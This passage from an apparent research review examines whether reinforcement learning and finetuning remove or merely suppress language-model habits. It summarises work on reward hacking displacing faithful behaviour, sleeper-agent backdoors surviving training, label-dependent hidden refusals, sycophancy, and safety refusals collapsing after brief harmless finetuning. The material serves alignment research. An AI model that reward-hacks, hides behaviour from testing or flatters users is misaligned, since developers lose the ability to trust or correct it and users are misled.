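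This does not last, because once nearly all attempts are faithful, the average reward is close to 0.8. Faithful attempts then have almost no advantage, while hacks have an advantage of 0.2. With enough further training, hacks replace faithful attempts. The same delay occurs when a policy gets trapped near a second-best answer, but here the developer would prefer the policy to stay there. A developer who stopped training early would see a faithful model, even though hacks still earned more reward.

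Geodesic also simulated training with small groups of sampled responses. When two equally rewarded behaviours started out equally likely, the one a run ended up favouring varied, because whichever appeared more often in the first few groups gained a lead. With unequal rewards, some runs learned to hack even from starting points where training with exact gradients led to faithful behaviour in the same number of steps. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a starting policy is safe.

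The same calculation applies when the reward function can't distinguish between two reasons for the same behaviour. In another version of the toy model, an aligned and a misaligned motive lead to equally good results in training but different results elsewhere. Whichever motive starts out more common becomes dominant, and the training rewards look identical either way. Barzdukas and colleagues observed similar selection in real language models they had first taught a mixture of policies.

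Geodesic presents the toy model as a source of intuition, not as proof that large models behave this way. The toy model has only three behaviours, each with a fixed average reward. In a real model, training can also make a behaviour more successful, and this can change which behaviour dominates.

### Which format wins after pretraining on a mixture

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to know which behaviours the models had seen in pretraining. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters and learned from mathematical texts and up to three sets of worked problems with recognisable formats. The solutions were written as code in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, each in a different style, and in ordinary language in OpenMathInstruct2.

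The researchers then used PPO to train the models on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward did not depend on the format, but the models still settled on one format from the pretraining data and largely stopped using the others. A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the problems, when its accuracy also rose the most.

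The format that came to dominate during reinforcement learning was usually the one in which the pretrained model was most accurate, even if another was more common at first. One small model started with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but it soon used TinyGSM almost exclusively. Reinforcement learning can therefore reverse a model's most common behaviour when the alternative is already fairly common and earns more reward. Reversal is much harder when the wanted behaviour starts at 0.1%.

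Training sometimes favoured the less accurate format. When the researchers doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data in the pretraining mixture, the model started with similar shares of the two formats and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but training settled on OpenMathInstruct1. The final model was less accurate than the one that had switched to TinyGSM, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training.

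The larger models tended to settle on ordinary language. One 1-billion-parameter model did so even though ordinary language was its least common format at the start and its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate. It still ended up more accurate than the smaller model trained on the same mixture. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at solving problems in ordinary language, while smaller ones depend more on simple code.

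Neither the starting frequency nor the starting accuracy of a format fully predicts these results. A toy model with fixed rewards would eventually favour the most accurate format. Real training also improves the solutions within each format, possibly faster in some formats than in others. This could explain why a format that started out both rarer and less accurate became dominant in the larger language model, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

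The KL penalty affected how far the model shifted to a single format. With β = 0.001, the small model trained on all three datasets used the TinyGSM format almost exclusively, and removing the penalty gave similar results. With β = 0.01, it mostly used the TinyGSM format but still wrote some solutions in ordinary language. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same with either value. The chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of training with the weaker penalty but stayed stable with the stronger one.

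GRPO also led the models to converge on one format, although training was less stable. Repeated supervised finetuning on the models' own correct solutions caused only a mild shift, probably because each round started again from the original pretrained model.

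## Is reversing a habit really harder than learning something new?

Reversing a habit is not in itself harder than learning something new. A simple softmax model replaces one strong habit up to twice as fast as it replaces many scattered errors, if the wanted behaviour starts out equally rare in both cases. Reversal is usually harder in practice because a strong habit leaves little probability for anything else, often earns part of the reward, and comes from many different contexts in pretraining.

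### One habit or a thousand errors

Suppose two models each give the wanted answer 0.1% of the time. The first gives the same habitual answer the rest of the time. The second spreads the other 99.9% evenly over 1,000 wrong answers, as a model might when guessing at an unfamiliar task. Only the wanted answer earns a reward.

The reward spread is the same for both models, and so is the chance that a group of responses contains a success. The models differ only in how their wrong answers respond to an update. The exact gradient raises the wanted answer's logit at a rate of p(1−p) and lowers the logit of each wrong answer i at a rate of pπᵢ, where πᵢ is that answer's probability. Putting these rates through the softmax gives

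dp/dt = p² × [(1−p)² + sum of πᵢ² over the wrong answers]

The first term in the brackets comes from raising the wanted answer's logit and the second from lowering the others. With a single habit, the sum equals (1−p)², which gives the earlier two-answer equation, 2p²(1−p)². The habit's logit falls as fast as the wanted answer's rises, so the gap between them closes twice as fast as it would if only the wanted answer's logit moved. With 1,000 equally likely wrong answers, each of their logits falls a thousandth as fast as the wanted answer's rises, so nearly all the progress comes from that rise.

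The table shows how long the wanted answer takes to rise from 0.1% to 50%, in the same time units as before.

| Equally likely wrong answers | Plain policy gradient | GRPO with very large groups | Supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 506 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 675 | 42 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 921 | 57 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,012 | 63 | 7.9 |

Spreading out the errors can at most double the time, whereas lowering the wanted answer's starting probability from 0.1% to 0.01% makes a plain policy gradient about ten times slower. In this model, then, a strong habit is hard to reverse only because it makes the wanted answer rare.

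The result depends on what the developer measures. In the second model, each wrong answer has a probability of just under 0.1%, so the wanted answer is already the most likely one by a tiny margin. If the developer always uses the model's most likely answer, the second model needs no training, while the first takes 506 units to change.

### When equally rare answers are not equally learnable

The calculation assumes that all the wrong answers earn the same reward. In the three-answer example from Mei and colleagues, the delay is far longer for the same starting probability when the wrong answer with the highest reward earns almost as much as the wanted answer.

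It also assumes that every answer has its own logit, whereas a real network shares its weights between prompts. In their mathematics experiments, Chen and colleagues found "unlearnable" problems, which models failed to learn despite sampling correct answers. The starting model assigned correct answers about the same range of likelihoods whether the problems were unlearnable, learnable or easy, and PPO's clipping affected all three groups about equally. In much longer runs, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply, but performance on separate test problems fell at the same time.

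A model also has to recognise when the new behaviour applies, and some cues are easier for it to detect than others. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue film reviews. The model earned a reward for positive text if the prompt had a target feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text if it did not. The prompts also contained a misleading feature, such as the word "review", which usually appeared with the target.

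The researchers began with a version of GPT-2 that did not favour positive text, so neither positive nor negative continuations were rare. They measured how easily a classifier could detect each feature from the model's internal representations, then varied the share of training prompts in which the misleading feature appeared without the target feature.

When the target was the easiest feature to detect, the model learned to rely on it without any such counterexamples. For three harder targets, it needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts before it did well on new prompts that had only the misleading feature. In the hardest task, where the target depended on counting spaces, a high share of counterexamples also made reward drop sharply on prompts that contained both features, possibly because the model had learned to write negative text every time.

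This suggests that a developer may find it easy to teach a model to disagree with users but hard to teach it to disagree only when the users are wrong. The evidence is limited because Cruz and colleagues used small models, tested one pair of features at a time and left out runs that did not reach a good policy.

### Why a strong habit usually leaves the wanted behaviour further behind

If a habit has a probability of 99.9% and the wanted behaviour makes up a tenth of the remaining 0.1%, the wanted behaviour starts at 0.01%. If the habit had a probability of 90% instead, the same share of the remainder would be 1%. A plain policy gradient would then be nearly a hundred times faster, and the developer would need about a hundredth as many samples.

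An unfamiliar task can be worse than this. In the earlier example, a model guessing ten tokens in a row starts with a one in 10 billion chance of success, even though it has no habit to overcome. By contrast, a model that habitually agrees with users can often write a good correction when asked. It already has the ability and only needs to use it in more situations, so reversing its habit may be easier than teaching a difficult new skill.

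Habits also tend to earn some reward, since pretraining and earlier finetuning are unlikely to have made a response common if it were always useless. If the habit earns 0.8 and the wanted answer earns 1, the difference is a fifth of what it was in the table, and a plain policy gradient takes about 2,500 units instead of 506. GRPO cancels this effect by dividing by the spread of the rewards, which shrinks by the same factor. Dividing by the spread does not help when the habit is the better response on most prompts and the wrong one on a few.

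Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied that situation in their game with keys and hammers. Training closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the starting model and the best possible player, unless the right switch was rare at the start.

Their experiments also help to separate the effect of how common a habit is from the effect of how rare its alternative is. Some rules appeared in only 900 of the 9 million training games. Before reinforcement learning, the models responded less to each failed attempt on these rules than on common ones. Afterwards, they responded as much on the rare rules as on the common ones. How often the right switch appeared in the training games mattered far more than how often the rule did.

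### The argument from data compression

The amount of pretraining may also make a habit harder to reverse. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are elastic, meaning that they tend to keep the distribution they learned in pretraining and return to it quickly when later training disturbs them.

Ji and colleagues base their theory on the link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns probability q to a text, an encoder can store that text in about −log₂ q bits, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. They treat the model as a compressor for three pooled datasets. The largest represents pretraining, a much smaller one represents alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), and the smallest represents some later finetuning. They describe each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences.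 The model's size determines how deep into the tree it can go, and the most common sequences get the shortest codes.

They then calculated what happens when the finetuning dataset grows slightly. The model's compression of each of the other two datasets changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data changes roughly 10,000 times as much as compression of the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on them applies the same force to both, but the stiff spring, which corresponds to the large dataset, stretches much less than the soft one.

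The theorem has some weaknesses as a description of real training. It describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, whereas developers train on them in sequence and usually stop using the pretraining data. It also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which the researchers acknowledge is the main limitation of their theory.

The direction of the effect is unclear too. Their normalised score is a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher score should mean shorter codes, but they interpret a higher score as worse compression. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the relative size of the two changes than about whether the model loses its alignment. The case for elasticity depends mainly on the experiments.

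### Testing resistance and rebound

The first experiment tested whether a model moves back towards an earlier distribution more easily than it moves forward. Ji and colleagues finetuned three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on three datasets covering general instructions, truthfulness and safety. They divided each dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each part.

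They then collected the saved copies' responses to new prompts. They trained the first copy on the second copy's responses to move forward, and the second copy on the first copy's responses to move back. They did the same for the other pairs of copies and compared the training losses.

The loss was lower for the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.1% and 30%. On the safety data, the difference was below 3% in six of the nine comparisons.

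The results are strikingly consistent, but the two directions used different texts, and the earlier copies' responses may have been easier to predict. The experiment also moved models back only to an earlier stage of finetuning, not to the pretrained model.

The second experiment tested whether models that had moved further from their pretrained behaviour returned to it faster. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They repeated this with safe answers followed by unsafe ones.

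The models trained on more positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the second phase and ended lower than the others'. The decline was steep, then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep part to the model's return to its pretrained distribution, and the flat part to its resistance to moving away from that distribution in the opposite direction.

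The levelling off is weak evidence on its own, because the share of positive reviews can't fall below zero. But that limit doesn't explain why the models with the most positive training ended up with the lowest share. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained on negative reviews first, so it wasn't specific to positive text.

The rebound was also stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial decline was faster and the later decline slower in larger models. Checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same trend as pretraining increased from 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also rebounded.

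All of these experiments used supervised finetuning, apart from one variant that used DPO on prepared pairs of responses. The developer supplied the desired text, so no model had to discover it by sampling. The results are therefore evidence about the pull of pretraining, but not about exploration. They also do not show that reversing a habit is harder than learning something new, because learning a new skill also moves the model away from its pretrained distribution.

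Later work gives some more evidence of this pull. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) finetuned two aligned chat models on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000. They compared the examples that produced the largest gradients with examples that produced moderate ones.

Training the Llama model on the large-gradient examples moved it further from its aligned state, and left it closer to its pretrained one, than training on the moderate examples did. The KL divergence from the aligned model was 0.14 after the large-gradient examples and 0.06 after the moderate ones, while the divergence from the pretrained distribution was 0.51 and 0.68, respectively. The Qwen model showed the same pattern, but with a smaller difference between the two sets of examples in its distance from the pretrained distribution.

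This shift need not come from a special force pulling the model back. Part of it may be a change of format, because the large-gradient examples mostly had very short answers, whereas aligned models prefer long ones. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples' gradients pointed from the aligned weights towards the pretrained ones, and found only a modest tendency to do so, limited to parts of the final layer.

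### How pretraining frequency affects unlearning

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested more directly whether behaviour learned from more examples is harder to change. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of people appeared ten times as often as the rest. The models learned to answer questions about this group sooner, but by the end of training their accuracy was about 80% for both groups. The comparison therefore began from similar behaviour, although the models' exact probabilities may have differed between the groups.

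The researchers then trained the models to stop answering questions about facts such as a person's employer. One method was gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the correct answer without specifying a replacement. In the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups at similar speeds. But when the researchers gave the model the beginning of a biography to continue, its score for filling in the employer was about 20 percentage points higher for people who had appeared often than for the others.

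The extra repetitions hardly protected the behaviour the training targeted, but they protected the same fact in another context. Larger models kept even more of this knowledge while they stopped answering the questions. When the researchers trained the models to say "I don't know" instead, the biographies stayed at least 98% intact for both groups, so frequency made no visible difference.

The researchers also tried to remove real facts, such as capital cities and who wrote which books, from the open model OLMo-7B. They counted how often each pair of names appeared close together in its pretraining data and compared a common group with one at least 100 times rarer. This time, frequency affected the answers themselves. The model lost rare facts faster, and when the researchers reworded the questions, it still answered more of them correctly for common facts than for rare ones.

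These results support the idea that habits learned from many examples are harder to change, but they do not come from reinforcement learning. Krishnan and colleagues lowered the probability of answers they already had, and the model did not have to find better ones. Common facts may also differ from rare facts in other ways, although the invented biographies avoid that problem.

### New strategies that the starting model almost never used

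Two studies from 2026 show that reinforcement learning can make a model reliable at things it almost never did before. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used an artificial language in which one symbol can expand into a string of others. They trained a small model on chains of single expansions and contractions, then used GRPO to train it to contract a long string back to a single symbol, rewarding it only for reaching the right symbol in the correct format.

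The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems by contracting the string one rule at a time. The starting model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test problems. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, even though the training set contained only easier ones.

It did this by learning valid shortcuts. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" can contract to "a" in one step. Single contractions dominated the successful responses at first, and shortcuts overtook them after about 12,500 training iterations.

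This does not contradict the finding that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what it samples. The starting model solved half of the easiest test problems within 64 attempts, so training had successes to reinforce, and the shortcuts the model learned on those problems also worked on harder ones. Models also learned shortcuts earlier and used them more if their pretraining chains contained long runs of contractions. A control model pretrained on about as many contractions, but in shorter runs, did much worse.

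Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar results when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, to simplify logic circuits. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts at four levels of increasing difficulty. Before GRPO, it rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. But neither experiment involved a strong habit that led to wrong answers. The single steps were correct, and they still earned a reward whenever the solution was short enough.

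The other study came closer to a reversal. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models on human chess games, then on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and finally with GRPO on chess puzzles. They compared the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning.

On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often brought a correct move into the model's top three from a starting probability below 5%. But the same training run also more often strengthened the wrong move the model had initially preferred, while the correct one stayed outside the top three. A move with a starting probability just under 5% is not very rare, since it would appear in more than half of all groups of 16 responses.

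Models that had seen more games in pretraining improved more with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and a language model with about 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. This need not conflict with the finding that more pretraining makes a model rebound more strongly, because the two results measure different things. Experience of chess gives a model better moves to choose from, while the rebound experiments trained models to undo what earlier finetuning had taught them.

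In one hard puzzle that Shen and colleagues examined, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Supervised finetuning then spread the probability over many moves, so the strong habit was gone before reinforcement learning began. Over 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the correct move became the most likely.

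## Does training remove the old behaviour or only suppress it?

Training usually suppresses an old behaviour and leaves much of what produced it in place. In experiments, old behaviours have persisted when the prompt contained a different label, and have returned after training on a hundred harmless examples. But most of this evidence comes from supervised finetuning, DPO and unlearning methods. The reinforcement learning experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted in the models.

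### What would count as removal

If training has removed a habit, the habit should not return when users reword their prompts, in contexts the training never covered, or after further training on something unrelated. No test covers every prompt, so evidence of removal is a matter of degree. A developer who samples 3,000 responses and never sees the habit can be 95% confident only that its rate on those prompts is below about 1 in 1,000. This test would probably miss a habit that appears in 1 in 10,000 responses, but a service that gives a million answers a day would produce it about 100 times daily.

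The softmax is one reason to expect suppression rather than removal. In the two-answer model, once the wanted answer reaches 99.9%, the old answer appears too rarely for training to penalise it much, so the logit gap barely grows. Any prompt or later update that reduces the gap by 6.9 makes the two answers equally likely again.

If a habit returns quickly under new training, that does not by itself show that it was only suppressed, because supervised finetuning quickly teaches a model to give rare answers whether or not it ever favoured them. To show that some of the habit remains, researchers need to compare the model with one that behaves the same way but never had the habit.

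### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built models in which a behaviour can disappear in one context and spread in another. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice questions, using the same questions for both labels. They finetuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small chat model from Google, on 1,500 responses by two invented characters, who each begin by giving their name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. The finetuned model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

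The researchers then used reinforcement learning on label A alone, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65, while its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

Before reinforcement learning, the model refused about half the questions under each label. After training, it almost never refused under label A and always refused under label B. A developer who tested the model only under label A would conclude that it had stopped refusing.

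Barzdukas and colleagues call this policy selection. In the idealised version, the model is a weighted mixture of fixed policies, and reinforcement learning changes only the weights:

π = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + …

If the weights come from a softmax, each policy's logit changes at a rate equal to its weight times its advantage on the training prompts, following the same rule as a single answer's logit. Suppose Alice earns 0.6 under label A and Bob earns 0. With equal weights, the average reward is 0.3, so Alice's logit rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Over time, the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one approaches zero. Behaviour under label B does not affect these rates, and the policies themselves do not change.

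The trained model can still answer the questions it refuses, because it answers the same ones under label A. It is harder to tell whether Bob remains as a separate policy. The researchers had checked the original mixture by starting responses with "I am Bob" and looking at what followed. Repeating that check after reinforcement learning would show whether the model can still answer as Bob under label B.

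Accuracy on the untrained questions also fell to zero in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in a version that used two different question sets instead of labels. In another version, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, and neither gave a name. There, the model usually refused under the untrained label but occasionally answered correctly.

The researchers also built a mixture of 20 policies, each answering under three of six labels and refusing under the other three. Reinforcement learning on three of the labels selected the one policy that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the other three.

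Another experiment labelled questions by year and used three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first the model used the 2024 policy 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 raised the share of the 2025 policy to 81%. The 2026 policy received the same reward on these questions but started out rarer, so the rich-get-richer effect favoured the 2025 policy. A second round, on questions labelled 2026, raised the share of the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout, so each round ended refusals for the year it trained on but not for 2027.

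These experiments show that policy selection can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary training. The researchers wrote the policies themselves and made them sharply distinct. They also left out any policy that answered under every label, so reinforcement learning had no general policy to select, whereas an ordinary chat model usually has one. They relaxed some of these artificial features one at a time, but found it difficult to relax them all at once.

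### Planted behaviours and pretrained ones

The earlier *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) also used supervised finetuning to plant behaviours in language models. According to Barzdukas and colleagues' summary, the unwanted behaviours survived later reinforcement learning when the training prompts lacked the trigger phrase. This is expected given the sampling obstacle, because without the trigger the model rarely produces the behaviour, and reinforcement learning has almost nothing to penalise.

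The Alice and Bob experiment goes further, because training under one label made the model worse under the other instead of leaving it unchanged. This happened whichever label was used in training, so the researchers did not have to choose the label in advance.

The survival of a planted behaviour is weak evidence about how likely a pretrained habit is to survive. A planted behaviour can depend on one phrase, which a training set can easily omit. A habit such as agreeing with users appears in many kinds of conversation, so ordinary prompts produce plenty of examples for reinforcement learning to penalise, but the developer also has far more contexts to cover.

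### What stays inside the model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked inside GPT-2 medium for what produces its toxic language, a behaviour learned in pretraining. Each layer contains a block that adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the model's internal state. The current state determines each vector's weight, and each vector makes certain words more or less likely.

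The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from the model's internal state, then searched for the vectors closest to the classifier's direction. Several of these vectors promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them while the model wrote lowered its toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed, but small changes across many layers shifted the model's internal state so that it activated those vectors less. When the researchers reactivated the vectors, the model produced toxic text again.

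The lack of change in the vectors is weak evidence by itself, because the rest of the model hardly changed either. The reactivation is better evidence, because it shows that the old components still worked. However, GPT-2 medium is a small model, and these vectors may not account for all of the reduction in toxicity.

Later work has studied how suppressed behaviour returns in larger aligned models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) finetuned models that had refused nearly all harmful requests. After finetuning on only 100 harmless examples, the models complied with up to 85.7% of such requests. The same amount of finetuning reduced accuracy by only about 10% in a comparison model trained on science questions.

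The refusals can be traced through the model by converting the internal state after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In the aligned model, the signal for refusing overtook the signal for complying in the late layers. After the harmless finetuning, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal grew earlier and became stronger. Starting the response with a fixed refusal-like phrase halved the success rate of harmful requests without changing the weights. A few safety examples also restored the refusals.

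Guo and colleagues conclude that the finetuned models still recognised harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer led them to refuse. Alignment had suppressed the tendency to comply without removing it, and the harmless finetuning then did the same to the tendency to refuse.

The talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* describes a similar case, in which disabling neurons related to reasoning sharply reduced a model's harmful answers. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes that finetuning shifts safety behaviours to less influential parts of the network without erasing them.

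### One inhibitor or several

If training adds something that blocks a behaviour, a single block might cover many topics. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, proposed this to explain why retraining a model on part of the knowledge it has unlearned often restores the rest. They suggest that unlearning adds a shared inhibitor that works only in certain contexts, and that retraining on any part of the material disables it.

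They tested this by trying to make the model build several inhibitors. They divided the material into parts A, B and C, then made the model unlearn A while it continued to practise B and C, then A and B while it practised C, and finally all three. An inhibitor that suppresses A but spares B and C has to be specific to A, so retraining on B or C should leave it in place. Retraining on A could still restore B and C.

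A simple classifier of points on a plane behaved as predicted. After ordinary unlearning of two parts, A and B, retraining on B brought accuracy on A back to 93%. After layered unlearning, retraining on B brought accuracy on A back to only 30%, while retraining on A still restored accuracy on B almost completely.

The researchers then tested Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. The table shows its accuracy on one part of this material after they retrained it on another part, using either questions or ordinary text. The unlearning method disrupts the model's internal representations of the material.

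| Retrained on, then tested on | Ordinary, questions | Layered, questions | Ordinary, text | Layered, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B, then A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C, then B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A, then C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

Layered unlearning protected the earlier parts but not the later ones, which fits the prediction. Retraining on text weakened the protection considerably, so even the layered method did not fully remove the knowledge. The inhibitors remain a hypothesis that Qian and colleagues inferred mainly from these patterns. They did not test whether unrelated, harmless finetuning would also bring the knowledge back.

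Reinforcement learning might also produce a shared inhibitor, since the models in the game with keys and hammers seemed to switch tools through a single mechanism. Such a mechanism helps a reversal spread, but it could let later training undo the reversal everywhere at once.

### Return after harmless training

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes a general explanation for why old behaviours return after training on harmless data. On this account, long early phases of training establish a dominant pattern of behaviour, and later phases, such as alignment, move the model only a short distance from it. Further finetuning then tends to move the model partly back. Ji and colleagues described a similar rebound, but the new study measures the movement inside the network.

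The researchers used the model's training history to define a reversion direction in its internal activations, which points back towards an earlier state. They measured the cosine between this direction and the model's actual movement during harmless finetuning, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In the main experiment, the cosine was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20, when about 42% of the squared length of the movement lay along the reversion direction.

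All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is low because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. With 4,000 dimensions, a typical cosine between two of them is about 0.016.

A stronger test was to block movement along the reversion direction. This changed the cosine at step 100 from 0.65 to −0.21, so the model moved slightly away from its earlier state. The rate of harmful responses was 8.5%, compared with 19.0% without the block, and performance on the new task barely fell. The reversion direction therefore seems to cause part of the return. The remaining harmfulness suggests that other causes contribute, unless the model was already that harmful before finetuning. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* does not claim to have found the only direction that matters for safety, or to have observed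 the dominant pattern.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, made the comparison needed to distinguish a surviving trace of a behaviour from ordinary fast learning. They finetuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters towards a behaviour, such as giving safe answers or writing positive film reviews, then trained them in the opposite direction until the behaviour was within half a percentage point of its original rate. Finally, they repeated the first kind of training.

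Models that had a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster in the third. All the models had behaved almost identically just before the third stage, so the difference must have come from something not visible in their behaviour.

The same happened when the first stage taught models to give bad advice, which led to misbehaviour on other topics. Training on good advice corrected the models, but a few steps of training on bad advice then brought the misbehaviour back. This test used only 44 prompts and matched the models' behaviour less closely, to within 3 percentage points. All of these traces came from finetuning, not pretraining.

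Their theory suggests why even unrelated data can undo earlier training. Supervised finetuning raises the probability of the tokens in its examples and lowers the model's other likely tokens. Let S be the probability of an aligned response. In the simplest version of the theory, the pull away from alignment is proportional to

S × (sum of aᵢ²) − (1 − S) × (sum of bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the probability that token i comes next among aligned responses, and bᵢ is the same probability among the other responses. If S is 0.9 and every refusal starts with the same token, the first term is 0.9. If refusals start with ten equally common tokens, it is 0.09. As the theory predicts, models that had learned one fixed refusal sentence lost their safety training faster than models that had learned varied refusals, even when the later training data had nothing to do with safety.

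Huang and colleagues tested only supervised finetuning, and this part of their theory does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. If every response to an unrelated prompt earns the same reward, the expected policy gradient from that prompt is zero. Later reinforcement learning may therefore disturb a reversed habit less than later supervised finetuning does. This would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's earlier skills.

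### When suppression is enough

For many habits, suppression may be all a developer needs, provided it holds wherever people use the model. Users see only the model's responses, and the developer may want to keep the underlying ability. Deeper removal also has drawbacks. Layered unlearning takes several carefully tuned stages, and the researchers accepted losses of up to 10% in accuracy on other knowledge.

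Repairing a relapse can take comparatively little training, as when a few safety examples restored refusals. A developer who controls the weights and monitors the model's responses can therefore tolerate some relapses, especially into a harmless habit.

However, it is hard to check that suppression holds wherever people use the model. In the experiment with year labels, tests on questions from 2025 and 2026 would not have revealed the refusals in 2027. Anyone who finetunes the model can also undo the suppression by accident. For example, a company that adapts a model to science questions may test its accuracy on science but not whether it still refuses harmful requests.

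Choosing the finetuning data carefully may not prevent this. Guo and colleagues found that examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples whose gradients conflicted weakly, and random examples all did about the same damage. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced the early damage but protected the model less as the finetuning data grew.

Huang and colleagues advise developers not to judge alignment by behaviour alone, because two models that behave alike can differ in how easily a bad behaviour returns. When even one recurrence could do serious harm, or when other people will finetune the model, a developer can test for this by finetuning a copy on harmless data and checking whether the old behaviour returns.

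## What has happened when developers tried to correct unwanted behaviour?

Developers have used reinforcement learning to correct some unwanted behaviour, and the correction carried over to situations well outside the training. In other cases, a habit persisted because the reward did not penalise it, and sometimes the training created a new habit. The results seem to depend more on what the reward favoured and how varied the training situations were than on how strong the original habit was.

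### Sycophancy before and after human feedback

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, even when they are wrong. Researchers often blame it on reinforcement learning from human feedback, since people tend to like agreement. But in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained models that had received no human feedback.

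In a test by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and opinions, then asks the model to choose between two answers, one of which fits those opinions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) notes that larger models chose the user's preferred answer more often. The number of reinforcement learning steps made little difference, and models with no reinforcement learning behaved similarly, so human feedback had neither caused the habit nor removed it. Perez and colleagues suggested that models learn it from online discussions between people with similar views.

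In 2023 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's pretrained models and got different results, reported in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The pretrained model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if the user's opinion had no effect. Copying the original prompt more closely raised this only to 56.7%, and a different way of counting had little effect. The discussion that followed did not explain why the results differed. The two companies' pretraining data may have been different.

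More recent models are easier to study because some developers publish a copy after every stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three such model families in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The table shows how often each model agreed with the user on questions from the 2022 test. Preference training here means DPO or a related method. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then had a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

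| Model | Pretrained | After supervised finetuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
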